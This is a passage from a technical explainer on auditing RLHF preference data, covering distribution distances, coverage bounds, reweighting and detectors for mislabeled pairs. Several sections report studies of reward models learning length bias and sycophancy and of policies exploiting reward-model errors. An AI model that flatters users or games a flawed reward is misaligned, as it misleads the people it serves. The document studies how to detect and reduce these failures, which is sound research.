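The Wasserstein distance, also called the optimal transport distance or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share moved times the distance it moves. In the example, only everyday advice has a surplus, so a share of 0.05 must move from it to coding, 0.05 to health and 0.10 to law. If all topics are a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance is 0.20, the same as the total variation distance.

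If law were instead only 0.2 away from everyday advice, the cost would fall to 0.12, and if it were 3 away, the cost would be 0.40. A missing topic therefore adds less to the cost when the dataset contains something similar, which makes sense if the reward model can generalize from one to the other. But distance between embeddings is only a rough guide to whether it can. A question about a noisy neighbor and one about suing a noisy neighbor are close together, yet people may want a much more cautious answer to the second.

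Optimal transport matches each reference prompt with prompts in the dataset, and coverage is worst where the matched prompts differ most. Exact solutions are slow to compute for large datasets, so auditors usually work with samples or approximations.

Sampling error is a bigger problem because, in many dimensions, even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. The distance between them shrinks only as about n^(−1/d) for n items in d dimensions, so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much data. Real embeddings vary along fewer dimensions than they have coordinates, but an auditor should still reduce the dimensions first and compare the result with results from shuffled sets.

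Gretton and colleagues place the Wasserstein distance and the MMD in the same family. Each is the largest difference between a function's average on one set and its average on the other, taken over a class of functions. For the Wasserstein distance, the class contains the functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. For the MMD, the kernel defines the class, and the function with the largest difference is the witness function, up to scale.

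### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities themselves. From data to use, it is

KL = Σ (share of the data) × ln(share of the data / share in use).

In the example this is 0.230 − 0.043 − 0.035 = 0.152 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Law adds nothing to the sum because its share of the data is 0. In the other direction, from use to data, law contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10/0), which is infinite.

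An auditor looking for gaps should therefore measure the divergence from use to data, but a single example can change the result greatly. One law prompt among 100,000 would lower it from infinity to about 0.88. Adding a small constant to every share also makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the constant.

Computing the divergence requires the probability of every item under both distributions. Counting gives those probabilities for topics or languages, but estimating them for 1,536-dimensional embeddings is impractical. The terms of the sum show which topics differ between the distributions, but they don't identify individual prompts.

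### A classifier that tells the two sets apart

A classifier can replace a hand-chosen kernel. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label every item by its source, shuffle the items, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the two sets are the same size and come from the same distribution, accuracy should stay near 50%. In the example, no classifier given only the topic can exceed 60%, which is one half plus half the total variation distance.

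If a classifier guesses at random on n held-out items, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 2.5 percentage points for 400 items. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive an approximate formula for the power of the test. By that formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% needs about 150 held-out items to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level. A more flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer items for the test.

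One experiment used a small neural network to distinguish conference papers from different fields, such as deep learning and neuroscience. The network detected the difference in every trial of all five comparisons, using 138 to 394 test items. The standard MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, so the network's advantage was modest.

The classifier also gives each item a probability of having come from the dataset. According to *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019), the corresponding odds equal the ratio of the item's likelihoods under the two distributions, multiplied by a known constant, which is 1 when the two sets are the same size. The auditor can then read the reference prompts with the lowest probabilities.

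| Topic | Share of the data | Share in use | Witness | Term in KL, data to use | Ideal classifier's probability of "dataset" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.230 | 0.57 |
| Coding | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.043 | 0.43 |
| Health | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.035 | 0.33 |
| Law | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

A classifier will use any cue that separates the dataset from the traffic log. If the dataset cuts prompts off at 2,000 characters and the log doesn't, the classifier could rely on that, and the auditor would learn little about the topics. The auditor will probably need to remove a few such cues and repeat the comparison.

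### A missing group and a small distance

When a dataset and its reference set each contain 100,000 items, the difference between them will almost always be statistically significant. The size of the difference is more informative than the p-value, but the overall distance can be small even when a whole group is missing from the dataset.

Suppose the traffic has the same mix of topics as the dataset, except that 1% of prompts are about law. The total variation distance is 0.01, and the KL divergence from the dataset to the traffic is also about 0.01. The squared MMD is 0.00017, which is less than the average of about 0.0007 that chance alone would produce with 1,000 prompts from each source. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of 50.5%, and an 80% chance of detecting that this is above 50% would require about 62,000 held-out items instead of 150.

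If the assistant has 100 million users who all send similar numbers of prompts, that 1% may still be as many requests as a million people send.

An auditor can find the group much more easily by looking for it specifically. A sample of 1,000 traffic prompts contains about ten law questions, and a sample of 1,000 dataset prompts contains none. If each law question were equally likely to come from either source, the chance that all ten came from the traffic would be 1 in 1,024. This calculation is only valid if the auditor chose the group beforehand. Otherwise, the auditor can search for suspicious groups in one half of the data and test them in the other.

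### Why coverage matters for a linear reward model

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how coverage affects what a reward model can learn. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Each training pair then has a difference vector vᵢ, and the matrix

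S = (1/n) Σ vᵢvᵢ′

summarizes the directions in which the n training pairs differ. (It is a covariance matrix without the mean subtracted, so the order of the two responses doesn't matter.) For a new comparison with difference vector v, their result implies that the error in the predicted reward gap is at most

constant × √(v′S⁻¹v) × √((d + ln(1/δ))/n),

where d is the number of features and δ is the chance that the bound fails. This version assumes that S has an inverse. If S has none, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix. The constant grows quickly with the range of possible rewards, because people nearly always choose the same way in lopsided comparisons, and those choices carry little information.

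Suppose there are only two features, length and accuracy. Of 10,000 training pairs, 9,900 have the difference (1, 1), meaning that one response is both longer and more accurate, and 100 have the difference (1, −1), meaning that one is longer but less accurate. Then

S = [1, 0.98; 0.98, 1].

The value of √(v′S⁻¹v) is about 1 for a new comparison of the common kind and 10 for one between a longer response and a more accurate one. If people are close to evenly split in these comparisons, the standard errors of the reward gap are about 0.02 and 0.2, respectively. If the true gap were 0.2 in favor of the more accurate response, the estimated gap would then have the wrong sign about 16% of the time.

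Both features vary a lot in this dataset, so checking each one separately would find nothing wrong. But the data contain little evidence about which feature people were rewarding.

This dataset could even be perfectly representative. If one response is longer and the other more accurate in 1% of the current assistant's response pairs too, every distance between the two distributions is 0. But reinforcement learning then moves the assistant toward whatever scores well. If the reward model wrongly rewards length, long and inaccurate responses become more common, and the reward model has to score more of the comparisons it estimates least precisely. Adding 900 pairs of this rare kind would make the dataset less representative but cut the standard error for those comparisons from 0.2 to 0.06.

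Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses and prove that picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons are available. When the response with the highest lower bound on its reward is picked instead, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also suggest collecting labels where v′S⁻¹v is largest. S doesn't depend on the labels, so an auditor can find those comparisons before paying anyone to judge them.

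Some experiments support choosing comparisons this way. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) varied which responses the pairs were drawn from, in tests with math problems and general instructions. Reward models tended to be more accurate when more of the data consisted of comparisons that mattered for the task.

### From linear models to neural networks

The argument weakens for neural networks, because training a reward model usually changes its features as well as the weights on them. A matrix S computed before training may describe the wrong features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave confidence bounds for changing features as an open problem. A network may also give an unfamiliar prompt much the same features as a familiar one, so the comparison looks well covered when it isn't. The bound assumes that choices reflect the true reward, so it doesn't cover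 systematic errors in the labels.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton et al., 2024) derives a bound of the same form for a neural reward model, using the features in its last layer and assuming an infinitely wide network. In a synthetic test with known true rewards, the resulting uncertainty measure tracked the reward model's errors. An auditor would have to train a trial reward model to use this measure.

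They also build their matrix from single responses instead of differences between paired responses. This could miss the problem in the length and accuracy example, where the dataset may contain long, short, accurate and inaccurate responses but rarely compare a longer response with a more accurate one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar confidence region, based on the features of the assistant's responses before reinforcement learning.

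### Weighting Arena votes toward a target

If a dataset has the wrong mix, a developer can give some pairs more weight than others. In the four-topic example, dividing each topic's share in use by its share of the data gives weights of 0.75 for everyday advice, 1.33 for coding and 2 for health. Weighting can't make up for the missing law examples, because the dataset has no law pairs.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, directly learn the weights that make a reward model do best on a small target set, rather than trying to match two distributions. Their training data were 155,577 Arena votes, excluding ties and multi-turn conversations.

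Every pair starts with a weight of 1. After part of a training run, the method calculates how giving each pair slightly more weight would have changed the loss on the target set. This quantity, the metagradient, accounts for all the training steps in that part of the run. The method then raises the weights of pairs that helped and lowers the others, never below 0. In most experiments, the researchers split a run into ten parts, updated the weights after each and repeated the run several times. The reward model had only half a billion parameters.

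The Expert target contains 3,000 Arena votes on sophisticated, specialized prompts. The STEM target contains 6,796 comparisons on math, science and coding from other datasets. Qualified annotators judged some of the STEM comparisons, and others were labeled by whether the math was correct. Separate pairs from the same sources served as test sets.

On the STEM test set, weighting reduced the loss from 0.6631 to 0.5572. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model was barely better than guessing. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the recorded choice rose from about 52% to 57%. On the Expert test set, weighting lowered the loss for every size of training set, but with all 155,577 votes, the weights eventually began to overfit the 3,000 target pairs.

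Besides the unweighted model, the baselines included influence functions, TracIn and TRAK, three methods that estimate how much each pair contributes to the target and keep only the best pairs. In that comparison, weighting reached a STEM loss of 0.578, while TRAK, the best of the three, reached 0.619 with 90% of the pairs kept.

Stricter selection with TracIn, which kept only 10% of the pairs, raised the loss to 1.739, far worse than guessing. The shorter response was preferred in 81% of the selected pairs, compared with 40% in the full dataset. Driss and colleagues don't show that this skew toward shorter responses caused the high loss, but a developer who selects data to fit a target should check what else the selection has changed.

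They also tested whether the target pairs would be more useful as ordinary training data. Results were best when they used 250 of the pairs to set the weights and trained on the rest, regardless of how many target pairs were available.

The results for both targets are losses, and a loss can fall without any change in accuracy if the model becomes less confident in its mistakes. *LRHP* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy, using a simpler method. It started with a few thousand target pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and selected similar pairs from a pool of other preference datasets for extra training. With a Llama 3 model, accuracy on helpfulness was 70.5% without extra pairs, 71.2% with randomly chosen ones, 73.0% with pairs chosen by ordinary embeddings, and 75.1% with pairs chosen by embeddings trained on preference data. Random pairs added only 0.7 points, so most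 of the 4.6-point gain came from how the pairs were chosen.

### Who chooses the reference set

All these results depend on the chosen target. Arena used its own filter to define the Expert target, and only about 5.5% of its votes pass. Optimizing for that target makes the weight of all the other votes depend on this small share. That may be right for a tool aimed at specialists, but people have to decide whose preferences matter, because a distance measure can't determine that.

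Deployment traffic represents only the people who already use the assistant. If people get poor answers in Swahili, they may stop asking, and Swahili can then disappear from the reference set too. A random sample of prompts also gives heavy users more weight than a random sample of users would. Traffic has no preference labels, so matching a dataset to it does not show whether the annotators resemble the users.

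Another preference dataset would have labels, but any difference from it would be harder to interpret. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares datasets that are supposed to cover the same kind of preference, such as harmlessness. These datasets differ in prompts, responses and labeling rules all at once, so the comparison can't show which of these makes reward models do worse on a new dataset. An auditor can narrow down the cause by testing prompts and difference vectors separately, then comparing labels on similar pairs.

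A developer may also want the dataset to differ from ordinary traffic. More than a quarter of the original HH-RLHF comparisons came from workers who were trying to provoke bad behavior, probably a far larger share than in ordinary traffic. Reducing that share to match the traffic would reduce every measured distance between the two, but it would also leave the reward model with less evidence about requests where mistakes could be serious. It makes sense to decide how common each kind of prompt should be before measuring the dataset's distance from that mix.

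## Scoring single pairs as outliers or labeling errors

Comparing whole datasets can reveal a missing topic, but not which individual labels are wrong. To find those, an auditor can give each pair an outlier score and read the pairs with the highest scores. Some detectors use only embeddings. Others use a trial reward model's predictions, how those predictions change during training, or the model's gradients.

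### Distance from other pairs

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an item lies from the center of a reference set, allowing for the directions in which the set naturally varies. If the reference set has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of an item x is

√((x − μ)′Σ⁻¹(x − μ)).

Suppose two features of a response, length and detail, each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the center, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because long responses are much more likely to be detailed than vague.

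The k-nearest-neighbor score is the distance from an item to the kth closest item in the reference set. It doesn't assume that the data form a single cluster. If a dataset contains 30 similar pairs in Welsh, they get low scores when k is 5 and high scores when k is 50. Setting k to 1 is risky because two copies of the same garbled response would make each other look normal.

Both scores can find gibberish, cut-off responses and text in an unexpected language, but they can hardly detect a flipped label. If x contains the embeddings of the prompt and the two responses in the order they appeared on the screen, flipping the label doesn't change x.

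If x is instead the chosen-minus-rejected difference vector d, a flip reverses it and changes the squared Mahalanobis distance by

4d′Σ⁻¹μ,

which is 0 if the average difference μ is 0. Suppose difference vectors follow a normal distribution in 100 dimensions, with a mean half a standard deviation away from zero. A linear rule based on that mean would predict 69% of the labels correctly, which is roughly what real reward models manage on helpfulness data. The squared distance averages 100 for sound pairs and 101 for flipped ones, but it typically varies by about 14 from pair to pair, so its AUC is only 0.52. Scoring the same pairs by d′Σ⁻¹μ, which measures whether the difference points in the usual direction, gives an AUC of 0.76. The difference vectors contain useful information about flips, but the distance discards most of it.

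### How well a trial model predicts the label

The auditor can train a trial reward model on the dataset to learn which responses annotators usually prefer, then check p, the probability the model gives to each recorded choice. A low p, also called low self-confidence, suggests a wrong label. The auditor could instead use the loss, −ln p, or the margin by which the rejected response outscores the chosen one, but with only two responses per pair, all three give the same ranking. Cleanlab, which Pan and colleagues used, is a detector of this kind.

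Entropy measures how unsure the model is about a pair, regardless of which response the annotator chose. If the model gives the chosen response probability p, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the same whether p is 0.9 or 0.1.

These scores come from a model that has trained on the labels it is supposed to check, and after several passes through the data (epochs), it may fit even the wrong ones. The auditor can split the data into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others, or average each pair's probability over all the epochs, including the early ones. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared these approaches on image and tabular data. Scoring with models that had not trained on the item didn't consistently help. The most reliable method averaged the probabilities over epochs and then computed the margin.

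Neither approach helps much if the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that human errors were harder to find than artificial ones, because the human errors were related to the text and models could learn them.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a related problem in reward models trained on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels randomly swapped. Swapping about 16% of labels for one model, and 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about quality, yet the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39. A detector based on that model's confidence would tend to flag pairs in which the shorter response won, even if the label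 was right.

### Predictions over the course of training

Dataset cartography, a method from 2020, uses the probabilities from every epoch. It places each item on a map by the mean and standard deviation of the probability that the model gave to its label. Here are three invented preference pairs:

| Pair | p in epochs 1 to 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and correctly labeled | 0.70, 0.85, 0.92, 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
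| Mislabeled | 0.15, 0.30, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| People are evenly divided | 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

In the last epoch, the mislabeled pair looks fine and the divided pair looks the most suspicious. The mislabeled pair ranks slightly ahead as the most suspicious by its mean across epochs, and the standard deviation separates the two more clearly. An auditor can compute all of these from one training run if it saves its predictions.

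Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to preference data in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, using scores for each response instead of training dynamics. The scores come from a language model acting as judge, an existing reward model, or similarity to a reference answer from a strong model. The map plots each prompt by the mean and variance of its responses' scores. To find doubtful labels, they compute the cosine similarity between the annotator's ratings and these scores.

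One prompt asked for only the name of the singer of a song in the film *Overboard*. The response that gave just the name, LaVern Baker, got a rating of 2.75, while two worse responses got 3.25 and 3.0. The similarity scores were 1.0 for the right answer and at most 0.22 for the others, which exposed the bad ratings. (The annotator was GPT-4, not a person.)

Cosine similarity is a poor choice for pairs, however. If an annotator rates two responses 4 and 5, and the other source scores them 0.9 and 0.8, the two sources disagree about which response is better, but the cosine is still 0.986. Swapping the second source's scores so that the two agree only raises it to 0.999. Comparing each source's difference between its two scores would work better.

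Lee and colleagues also trained models on the 1% of prompts with the highest cosines and the 1% with the lowest. With one training method, the high-cosine data gave a clearly higher win rate on a standard test (30.3% against 25.6%). With another, the low-cosine data did slightly better (30.9% against 30.0%). Low cosines may identify bad labels, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

### Errors, hard cases and minority views

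A high loss means that the model predicted the other choice. The annotator may have clicked on the wrong response, the comparison may have been hard, or the annotator may have wanted something that most people don't.

Suppose 98% of people prefer response A, 2% prefer B, and 5% of clicks are mistakes. About 6.8% of the recorded votes will be for B, and 72% of those will be mistakes. If people instead split 70 to 30 in favor of A, 32% of votes will be for B, but only 11% of those will be mistakes. A vote against the majority is therefore much more likely to be a mistake when people nearly all agree. If the trial model's probabilities matched how people really divide, the auditor could concentrate on pairs with a very low p.

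A reward model's confidence in a pair often doesn't match how much people agree on it. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had compared the same responses. They tried to identify the pairs that divided annotators by looking for small gaps between a reward model's scores for the two responses. Standard reward models had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Such a model may give A a 95% chance of being preferred when a third of people prefer B, which makes a sincere vote for B look like a labeling error. Models that predicted a range of opinions for each response did somewhat better, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.65 for the researchers' own designs.

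Divided pairs are also common, making up 39% of the MultiPref dataset and 24% of HelpSteer2. In the samples the researchers read, differences in how much detail people wanted played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in only 14% and 24%. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) found a similar pattern in other kinds of labeling. Most minority labels in its two datasets, one of them about sexism, were valid opinions.

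The best direct test of whether detectors can separate errors from valid disagreement comes from another task. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged everyone's explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanations for it. By this definition, 129 of 878 labels were errors.

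The researchers measured each detector by its average precision, which summarizes precision over the whole ranking. A random order would score 14.7%. Cartography reached only 22.8% using the mean probability and 22.3% using the standard deviation. About half of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspicious were valid labels for items that had more than one valid answer. GPT-4, which also had the explanations, reached 31.3%, but it is much weaker than current models. Ranking labels by how many of the four annotators gave them reached 40.8%, and ranking them by how often the other annotators accepted their explanations reached 46.5%.

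The best result, 50.4%, came from ranking labels by the number of annotators who gave them and breaking ties with cartography's mean. So training dynamics can help, but they work better alongside labels from several annotators than as a replacement for them.

Most preference datasets don't include each annotator's separate label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that major public ones have either one annotator per pair or a single consensus label, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) also reports that datasets with separate labels are scarce. In MultiPref, which does include them, crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about the same pair, so even a consensus label depends on whom the developer asked. For other datasets, an auditor could have a few people relabel the most suspicious pairs without seeing the original label. If they all choose the other response, the original label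 is probably an error. If they split, it may reflect a minority view worth keeping.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how giving one training pair more weight would change the model's loss on a chosen validation set. If ℓᵢ is the loss on pair i and L is the loss on the validation set, the influence of pair i is

−∇L′ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ describes how the pair's loss changes with each of the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Giving the pair slightly more weight moves the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, and multiplying this by ∇L gives the effect on the validation loss. A positive influence means the pair makes the model worse on the validation set.

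For a linear reward model, the gradient is −(1 − p)d, where d is the pair's difference vector. Suppose the features are length and accuracy, H is the identity matrix, and −∇L is (−1, 1), meaning that the validation set favors shorter, more accurate responses. If an annotator chose the longer, less accurate response, with d = (0.5, −0.4) and p = 0.6, the influence is +0.36. Choosing the other response would make it −0.54. Flipping a label always reverses the sign of the influence but hardly changes a distance.

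Computing H is impractical for a large model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained about 42 million parameters on top of an 8-billion-parameter language model, so H would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They used DataInf, an existing approximation. If gᵢ is the gradient for pair i, λ is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix, then

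H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) Σ (I − gᵢgᵢ′ / (λ + gᵢ′gᵢ)).

Each term in the sum is the exact inverse of λI + gᵢgᵢ′, up to the factor 1/λ. The approximation averages these inverses instead of inverting the average of the matrices. The influence then depends only on dot products between gradients, so there is no need to build H.

The gradients for 100,000 pairs still take up about 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues shuffled each gradient's entries, randomly changed some of their signs, and added them up in 65,536 groups. This approximately preserves the dot products and reduces the storage to 24.4 gigabytes. With this compression, processing 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and computing the influences took another 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. The two versions' scores had a correlation of at least 0.93, and their AUCs were almost the same.

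A simpler approach treats H as the identity matrix, so the influence depends only on the dot product of the two gradients. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) finds that this works better for identifying helpful pairs, but possibly worse for identifying harmful ones.

### A test with labels flipped on purpose

Min and colleagues created two training sets of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs. In the first, they made the longer response the chosen one in a fifth of the pairs, which flipped 6.56% of all the labels. In the second, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how sycophantic each response was on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers flipped the label where the chosen response was less sycophantic by under 1.5 points, which was the case in 4.17% of the pairs. In a pilot study, the language models' ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, compared with 0.62 between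 two people.

The validation sets contained pairs without the bias in question. The Concise set had 2,629 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the Less Sycophantic set had 171 in which they preferred the less sycophantic one. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors used the trial reward model's internal activations for the chosen and rejected responses to measure how far each training pair was from these sets.

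| Detector | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy | Average precision, length | Average precision, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.237 | 0.121 |
| Self-confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 | 0.094 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 | 0.079 | 0.045 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.582 | 0.533 | 0.083 | 0.047 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.042 |

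Influence functions did much better than the rest. The two distance-based detectors did poorly even though the researchers picked the model layer that gave each its best AUC. An auditor couldn't choose the layer this way without knowing which labels are wrong.

But influence functions also had an advantage over self-confidence and entropy, because their validation set indicated which bias to look for. An auditor who suspected length bias could flag every pair in which the longer response won. In the length experiment, that rule would flag all the flipped pairs and between 61% and 72% of the others, depending on how often longer responses won before the flips. Its AUC would therefore be about 0.64 to 0.70, higher than that of every detector in the table except influence functions.

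An AUC of 0.80 still means a lot of reading. To catch 80% of the labels flipped for length, an auditor would have to accept a false positive rate of 33.6%. That means flagging about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, of which 14% would be flipped ones. (Some of the others may have been mislabeled in the original data.)

Min and colleagues also showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three examples, then asked them which response in each pair was more helpful. At the same false positive rate, influence functions found more of the flipped labels than either model. The smallest advantage was 5.3%, over GPT-4o on length. Showing Gemini up to 50 examples didn't improve its results. Both models date from 2024, so a current model might well do better.

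### Labels from the original annotators

Min and colleagues then computed influences on the original HH-RLHF labels. Four people, including two coauthors, judged the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the original labels.

| Pairs | Mislabeled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100, Concise validation set | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100, same training set | 13 | 69 | 18 |
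| Top 100, Less Sycophantic validation set | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random 100, same training set | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is better evidence than the artificial flips because nobody introduced these errors on purpose. In the Concise set, an auditor would find 3.6 times as many doubtful labels in the top 100 pairs as in 100 random pairs. In the Less Sycophantic set, the ratio is only 1.7, mainly because many of the random pairs also looked wrong.

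A pair counted as "mislabeled" if the new judges preferred the other response, so the category includes differences of taste. But Min and colleagues describe large differences in quality in many of the flagged pairs, including factually wrong responses that had been labeled better than accurate ones. The survey covers only the very top of the ranking, so it doesn't show how many errors are further down.

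### What the validation set determines

When Min and colleagues replaced the Concise validation set with the Verbose set, pairs in which the longer response had won, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost exactly reversing the original ranking. The influence function still worked the same way, but it now flagged pairs that conflicted with a preference for longer answers. It measures conflict with the validation set, and the auditor has to decide whether that conflict is a fault. If the validation set reflected only the majority's taste, sincere minority votes would look harmful.

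The full validation set, which contained both kinds of pair, detected the bias less well than the Concise set. So an auditor who doesn't know which bias to look for can use a general validation set, but should expect weaker results. The set can be small, since performance leveled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy.

The validation set has to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues repeated the length experiment with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the shorter response was more helpful, the AUC fell to 0.620, about the same as for self-confidence. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real ChatGPT users and are more varied than HH-RLHF's simple questions, and a newer model wrote its responses.

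The pairs that look most helpful may be unreliable even when the validation set is good. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and trained further on each third with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. As expected, the pairs that conflicted most with the validation set made the model worse on test data. But the pairs that agreed with it most lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, while the middle third lowered it steadily. They also found that a pair that helps one model can harm another, so an auditor should probably recompute the scores when the reward model changes.

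Min and colleagues also tried to correct an annotator's priorities, in a simulation with 8,218 training pairs from HelpSteer2. An expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, both rated responses by a weighted sum of scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but their weights differed. Alice labeled only 432 validation pairs. Using influence functions, the researchers split Bob's pairs into a more harmful and a more helpful half. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the halves apart by the four scores, and replaced Bob's weights with the classifier's.

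Bob had agreed with Alice on about 73% of labels, and the new weights raised that by 15.8%. Splitting the pairs by Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbors lowered his agreement with her. But Alice's four scores for each response were identical to Bob's, and real annotators may also disagree about how correct or coherent a response is.

### Flipping the flagged labels

Finding wrong labels is only useful if correcting them improves the reward model. Min and colleagues flipped the labels with the most harmful influence and retrained. They tried flipping 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times as many labels as they had corrupted.

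| Training labels | Concise | Verbose | Less Sycophantic | More Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the added bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| After flipping half as many | 54.5% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| After flipping the same number | 59.4% | 40.8% | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| After flipping 1.5 times as many | 64.1% | 38.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Original HH-RLHF labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 62.6% | 74.0% |

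Accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on the Concise set and 16 on the Less Sycophantic set, beyond what the original labels achieved. Min and colleagues suggest that the flips also corrected biases already in HH-RLHF. That may be partly true, but they chose the flips to reduce the loss on the same two sets they used to measure the gains, so a fair test would need separate pairs.

Accuracy also fell on the opposite sets, so some of the flips may have replaced one bias with another. Accuracy on the two sycophancy sets combined still improves, from 64.2% to 70.1%, compared with 67.9% for the original labels. For length, it rises only from 47.1% to 49.3%, and even the original labels give 49.0%, slightly worse than guessing. We would not expect a working reward model to do so badly on HH-RLHF, so the length results are weak evidence about whether the repairs would help in practice.

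### Cost and requirements

| Detector | Needs a trial reward model? | Needs trusted labels? | Work for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between text embeddings | No | No | Embed the texts |
| Distance between model activations, as in Min and colleagues' test | Yes | Yes, to put the reference responses in order | Run the model once |
| Self-confidence, loss or entropy | Yes | No | Run the model once |
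| Dataset cartography | Yes, with predictions from every epoch | No | Little beyond training |
| Alignment Data Map | No, but needs a judge, an existing reward model or reference answers | No | Score each response |
| Influence function | Yes | Yes, at least 50 to 100 pairs | Compute a gradient |

Lee and colleagues estimate that a reference score from GPT-4o costs about half a cent per example, compared with 67 cents for a human annotation. The computing time for influence functions depends heavily on the implementation. In the DPO study, computing influences for 5,000 pairs took almost 10 hours on a high-end GPU, for a model with only about a billion parameters. Min and colleagues processed 20 times as many pairs in a similar time with a larger model, by training only a small share of its parameters and compressing the gradients.

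The DPO study also tested a shortcut that took 5 minutes. It combines the model's margin between the two responses with the difference between its loss on the pair and the loss of a second model trained on the validation set. About 70% to 78% of the pairs it selected were also selected by influence. The shortcut still needs trusted labels, but it doesn't need gradients for each pair.

If an auditor has no trusted labels, it seems sensible to start with self-confidence averaged over epochs, because a trial reward model produces it with almost no extra work. People could then carefully label 100 pairs from the same source, which would make influence functions possible and take far less work than reading thousands of false alarms.

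These detectors may not be enough when a fault comes from many pairs that each contribute a little. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a method that measures how a model's activations change during DPO and flags the pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differ in the same direction. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%. In this paper, removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy. The paper's explanation is that the preference for agreement was spread across the dataset, though the method may instead have flagged the wrong pairs.

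## Finding habits that many annotators share

Outlier scores mostly miss a habit that many annotators share. If annotators tend to pick the response with more headings and bullet points, the pairs that fit this habit are typical of the dataset, and a trial reward model learns to predict them. Adding annotators who share the habit doesn't help, because a majority vote preserves it. Influence functions work best when the auditor already suspects a particular habit.

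To find a shared habit, an auditor needs to describe what annotators tend to reward and estimate how strongly they reward it. Someone then has to decide whether the habit is a fault.

### From difference vectors to descriptions

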